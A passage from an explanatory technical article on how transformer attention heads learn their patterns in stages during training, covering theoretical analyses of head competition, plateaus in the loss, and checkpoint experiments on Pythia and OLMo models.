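| 300 | Two on the most important group, one on the second |
| 1,000 | One on each group |

Yüksel and colleagues call the first stage competitive and the later ones cooperative. To see what the model had learned at each stage, they compared its predictions with those of models limited to the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full model's predictions came close to those of the 4-token model first, then the 8-token model and finally the 12-token model. The model therefore learned each attention pattern together with how to use the tokens that pattern retrieved.

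The heads learn the groups in order of importance rather than distance. When the most distant group was the most important, the heads learned it first, and the stages were generally easier to see. The stages also appeared with plain gradient descent, with two layers, with unlimited training data, and without the feed-forward layer, layer normalisation and residual connections.

#### Why all heads choose the same group first

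Every head in a layer receives the same error signal, so heads that start out almost alike get almost the same push. Yüksel and colleagues analyzed this in a simplified regression task with one position per group, where heads attend by position only. If position $k$ affects the output with strength $m_k$ (zero for irrelevant positions), its weight in each head starts out as approximately

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{t^2}{2n^3}\Big(m_k^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j m_j^2\Big)$$

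The values change in proportion to $t$, so they again move before the scores. Each position gains weight relative to an irrelevant position in proportion to the square of its strength. If each position is 1.7 times as strong as the next, the most important one gains 2.9 times as much as the second and 8.4 times as much as the third.

If the heads are exactly identical, they all converge on the most important position, and each supplies an equal share of the required output. If they differ slightly, the differences grow at most exponentially, so the heads stay close for a time that increases with the logarithm of their initial similarity.

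Once the heads jointly eliminate the error from the first position, the second position becomes the largest source of error. One head then shifts its attention there. While it still gives some weight to the first position, its new value matrix also acts on the token there and produces an unwanted output. The remaining heads learn to subtract this output, and the correction fades as the moving head completes its shift. Yüksel and colleagues saw the same temporary subtraction in a trained transformer without feed-forward layers. During training, a head's OV circuit can therefore contain effects that serve only to cancel those of another head.

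Their proof that the departing head ends up on the second position requires the head to start with a little weight outside the first position. Because of the factor $A_{ij}$, a head with exactly zero weight everywhere else would get no gradient and would not move. The proof also assumes that the other heads adjust their values quickly and that the departing head does not return.

#### What changes the number of stages

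In a simplified transformer, smaller initial attention parameters made learning slower. When these parameters were all zero, the heads stayed identical and learned only the first pattern. The heads therefore need random initial differences to learn different patterns, but these differences don't determine which pattern is learned first.

The gaps in importance determine how clearly the stages separate. When importance differed by a factor of 1.5 between groups, the loss fell in three distinct stages. With a factor of 1.3, the stages overlapped. With equal importance, the loss fell in two stages, because the model learned one pattern first and then the other two together.

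Smaller datasets led to fewer stages. With 600 training sequences, the model attended to the first two groups and gave the third very little weight, even after its value matrices had begun to fit noise. Stopping training early on a small dataset therefore gives a simpler model that uses only the most important positions. If a small model lacks a particular head, the reason may be that it had too little data to learn a weak signal, not that it can't represent the pattern.

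### Why training pauses between patterns

The shape of the loss gives a more general explanation of the pauses. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) studied a task in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* in which every sequence comes from a different random language. In each language, the next token depends on the previous $n-1$ tokens, and the model has to estimate the next-token probabilities from the sequence itself. The best method is to find earlier places where the same $n-1$ tokens occurred and count what followed. A simpler method matches only the last $k-1$ tokens, for some $k$ smaller than $n$.

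A two-layer attention-only model can use a longer or shorter history of tokens. Its first-layer heads attend to the tokens one back, two back and so on, and a second-layer head attends to positions with a matching history. The history is shorter when some of the first-layer heads are inactive. Varre and colleagues prove that these shorter-history solutions are what they call near-stationary points, where the gradient approaches zero as the sequences get longer and the attention scores get larger.

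The proof starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to any parameter $\theta$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(p_\theta - p\big)\cdot \frac{\partial \ln p_\theta}{\partial \theta}\Big]$$

where $p_\theta$ contains the model's probabilities, $p$ the true ones, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over languages and sequences. At a simpler solution, a small change in any parameter affects the predictions in a way that depends only on the language and the last $k-1$ tokens. Among all sequences from one language that share those tokens, the model's errors average to zero, because it already predicts as well as those tokens allow. The errors therefore cancel in the gradient. The model could do better by looking further back, but no small first step in that direction lowers the loss noticeably.

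Varre and colleagues observed this in a model with two first-layer heads, trained on 32-token sequences in which the next token depended on the last two. Both heads began with uniform attention. At the next plateau in the loss, both attended to the previous token, and the model predicted about as well as the method that matches one token. Later, one head shifted to the token two back, and the loss fell again. An attention-only model closer to the standard design went through the same stages.

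A near-stationary point explains why training slows near that point, but not why training reaches it or how long it stays there. Under further assumptions, solutions that match only the token two back are also near-stationary, so the theorem doesn't explain why both heads first attended to the previous token. The results also assume infinitely long sequences, whereas the experiment used sequences of 32 tokens.

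### Comparing the theories with language models

Each theory simplifies a different part of the problem. Tian and colleagues leave out position, and their proofs cover one layer and one head. The toy model of Zucchet and colleagues and the regression analysis of Yüksel and colleagues leave out content, so a token's identity cannot affect where the head attends. Varre and colleagues include both in a two-layer model, with position in the first layer and content in the second, but they analyze only the points where training slows, not the path between them. The training theorem for rotary models also assumes a single head in the first layer, so it does not cover competition between heads. All the proofs use artificial data.

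In all three analyses, the model learns the strongest available signal first. They also describe a similar order within each stage, with the model learning to use a token's value before it learns to attend to the token. Tian and colleagues assume this order by making the output layer learn quickly, while the other two analyses derive it from attention that starts out uniform.

Experiments on language models support the claim that attention changes suddenly from uniform to sparse. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia models, whose developers released many checkpoints from training. The study covered five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated string of digits. The probability it gave the right digit stayed low,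 then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. In the same interval, some heads went from roughly uniform attention to attending to the previous token or to the token to be copied.

Baherwani and colleagues then ran the copy saved before the jump, replacing the attention patterns of 16 heads with those from the copy saved after it. This recovered most of the missing ability, even though the value matrices were unchanged. The result fits the idea that values come first, since the earlier model could already use the right tokens once it attended to them. The researchers chose the 16 heads by how much each one helped, so the test shows that these patterns were sufficient but doesn't rule out relevant learning in the other heads. They also left out heads whose attention to the first token was rising for every query. The saved copies were up to 1,000 steps apart, so the "sudden" jump could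 have taken several hundred steps.

The timing of the jump varied with the random start. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did. None of this is visible in the overall training loss, which falls smoothly, probably because a language model learns many patterns at different times.

Evidence for the predicted effect of text length comes mainly from artificial tasks. Baherwani and colleagues trained four-layer models to predict rows of cells, where each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Longer rows led to longer plateaus, and with 512 cells per row the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers added a fixed bonus to the attention scores of the right cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at any length, so the hard part was learning where to attend.

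In a second task, sparser patterns were not always harder to learn. Each output was the parity of a fixed subset of the input bits, meaning whether that subset contained an odd or even number of ones. With 32 bits, models could learn subsets of one bit or all 32, but almost nothing in between. A head that must attend to one token has far fewer possibilities to distinguish than a group of heads that must find 16. More heads helped in both tasks, perhaps because each one is another chance to find the pattern.

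*$S^3$* (2026) reports that the entire fall in attention entropy in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model happened in about the first 2% of training, or roughly 3,000 of 143,000 steps. The measurement used ten fixed passages of mathematical reasoning. The early fall and the long flat stretch after it match the slowdown that Tian and colleagues predicted, although an average over heads could hide opposite changes in different heads.

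Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, found that in some heads of the Pythia and OLMo models, the typical size of the scores kept growing late in training, roughly as the cube root of training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. At that rate, a tenfold increase in time would multiply the scores by about 2.2, which is much faster than growth of order $\ln \ln t$.

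Their explanation depends on close calls. Let $\beta$ be the typical size of a head's scores, and suppose that the head already ranks the tokens correctly. It still spreads its weight in cases where the two best scores lie within about 1 of each other. In varied data, the share of such cases shrinks in proportion to $1/\beta$, and so does the loss they cause. The slope of the loss is then proportional to $1/\beta^2$, which gives

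$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \propto \frac{1}{\beta^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta \propto t^{1/3}$$

This may explain the difference from Scan and Snap, where the set of next tokens is limited and each has distinct clues, so few near-ties between the top two scores arise to sustain the error signal. Liu and colleagues confirmed that such near-ties occur in the language models. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model to reproduce another model's logits without the final softmax. The output layer's logits stopped growing, but the scores of some attention heads still grew at about the same rate, so the growth in attention scores does not depend on the output softmax.

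The two measurements are compatible if scores grow mainly in heads whose attention is already concentrated, where larger scores can lower the entropy only slightly. Under the cube-root law, at a constant learning rate, scores would grow by a factor of about 3.7 between 2% of training and the end. If this happened in every head, the average entropy would probably have fallen instead of staying flat.

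The prediction that heads divide up the work is the least tested. In the two-layer language model of Wang and colleagues, some heads changed roles during training and two ended up as previous-token heads, which fits the idea that heads share an early pattern and not all of them leave it. But natural text has no known ranking of positions by importance, so researchers would have to estimate one from the text, then save the model often enough during training to see whether the heads first converge on the strongest signal and then leave it one at a time.
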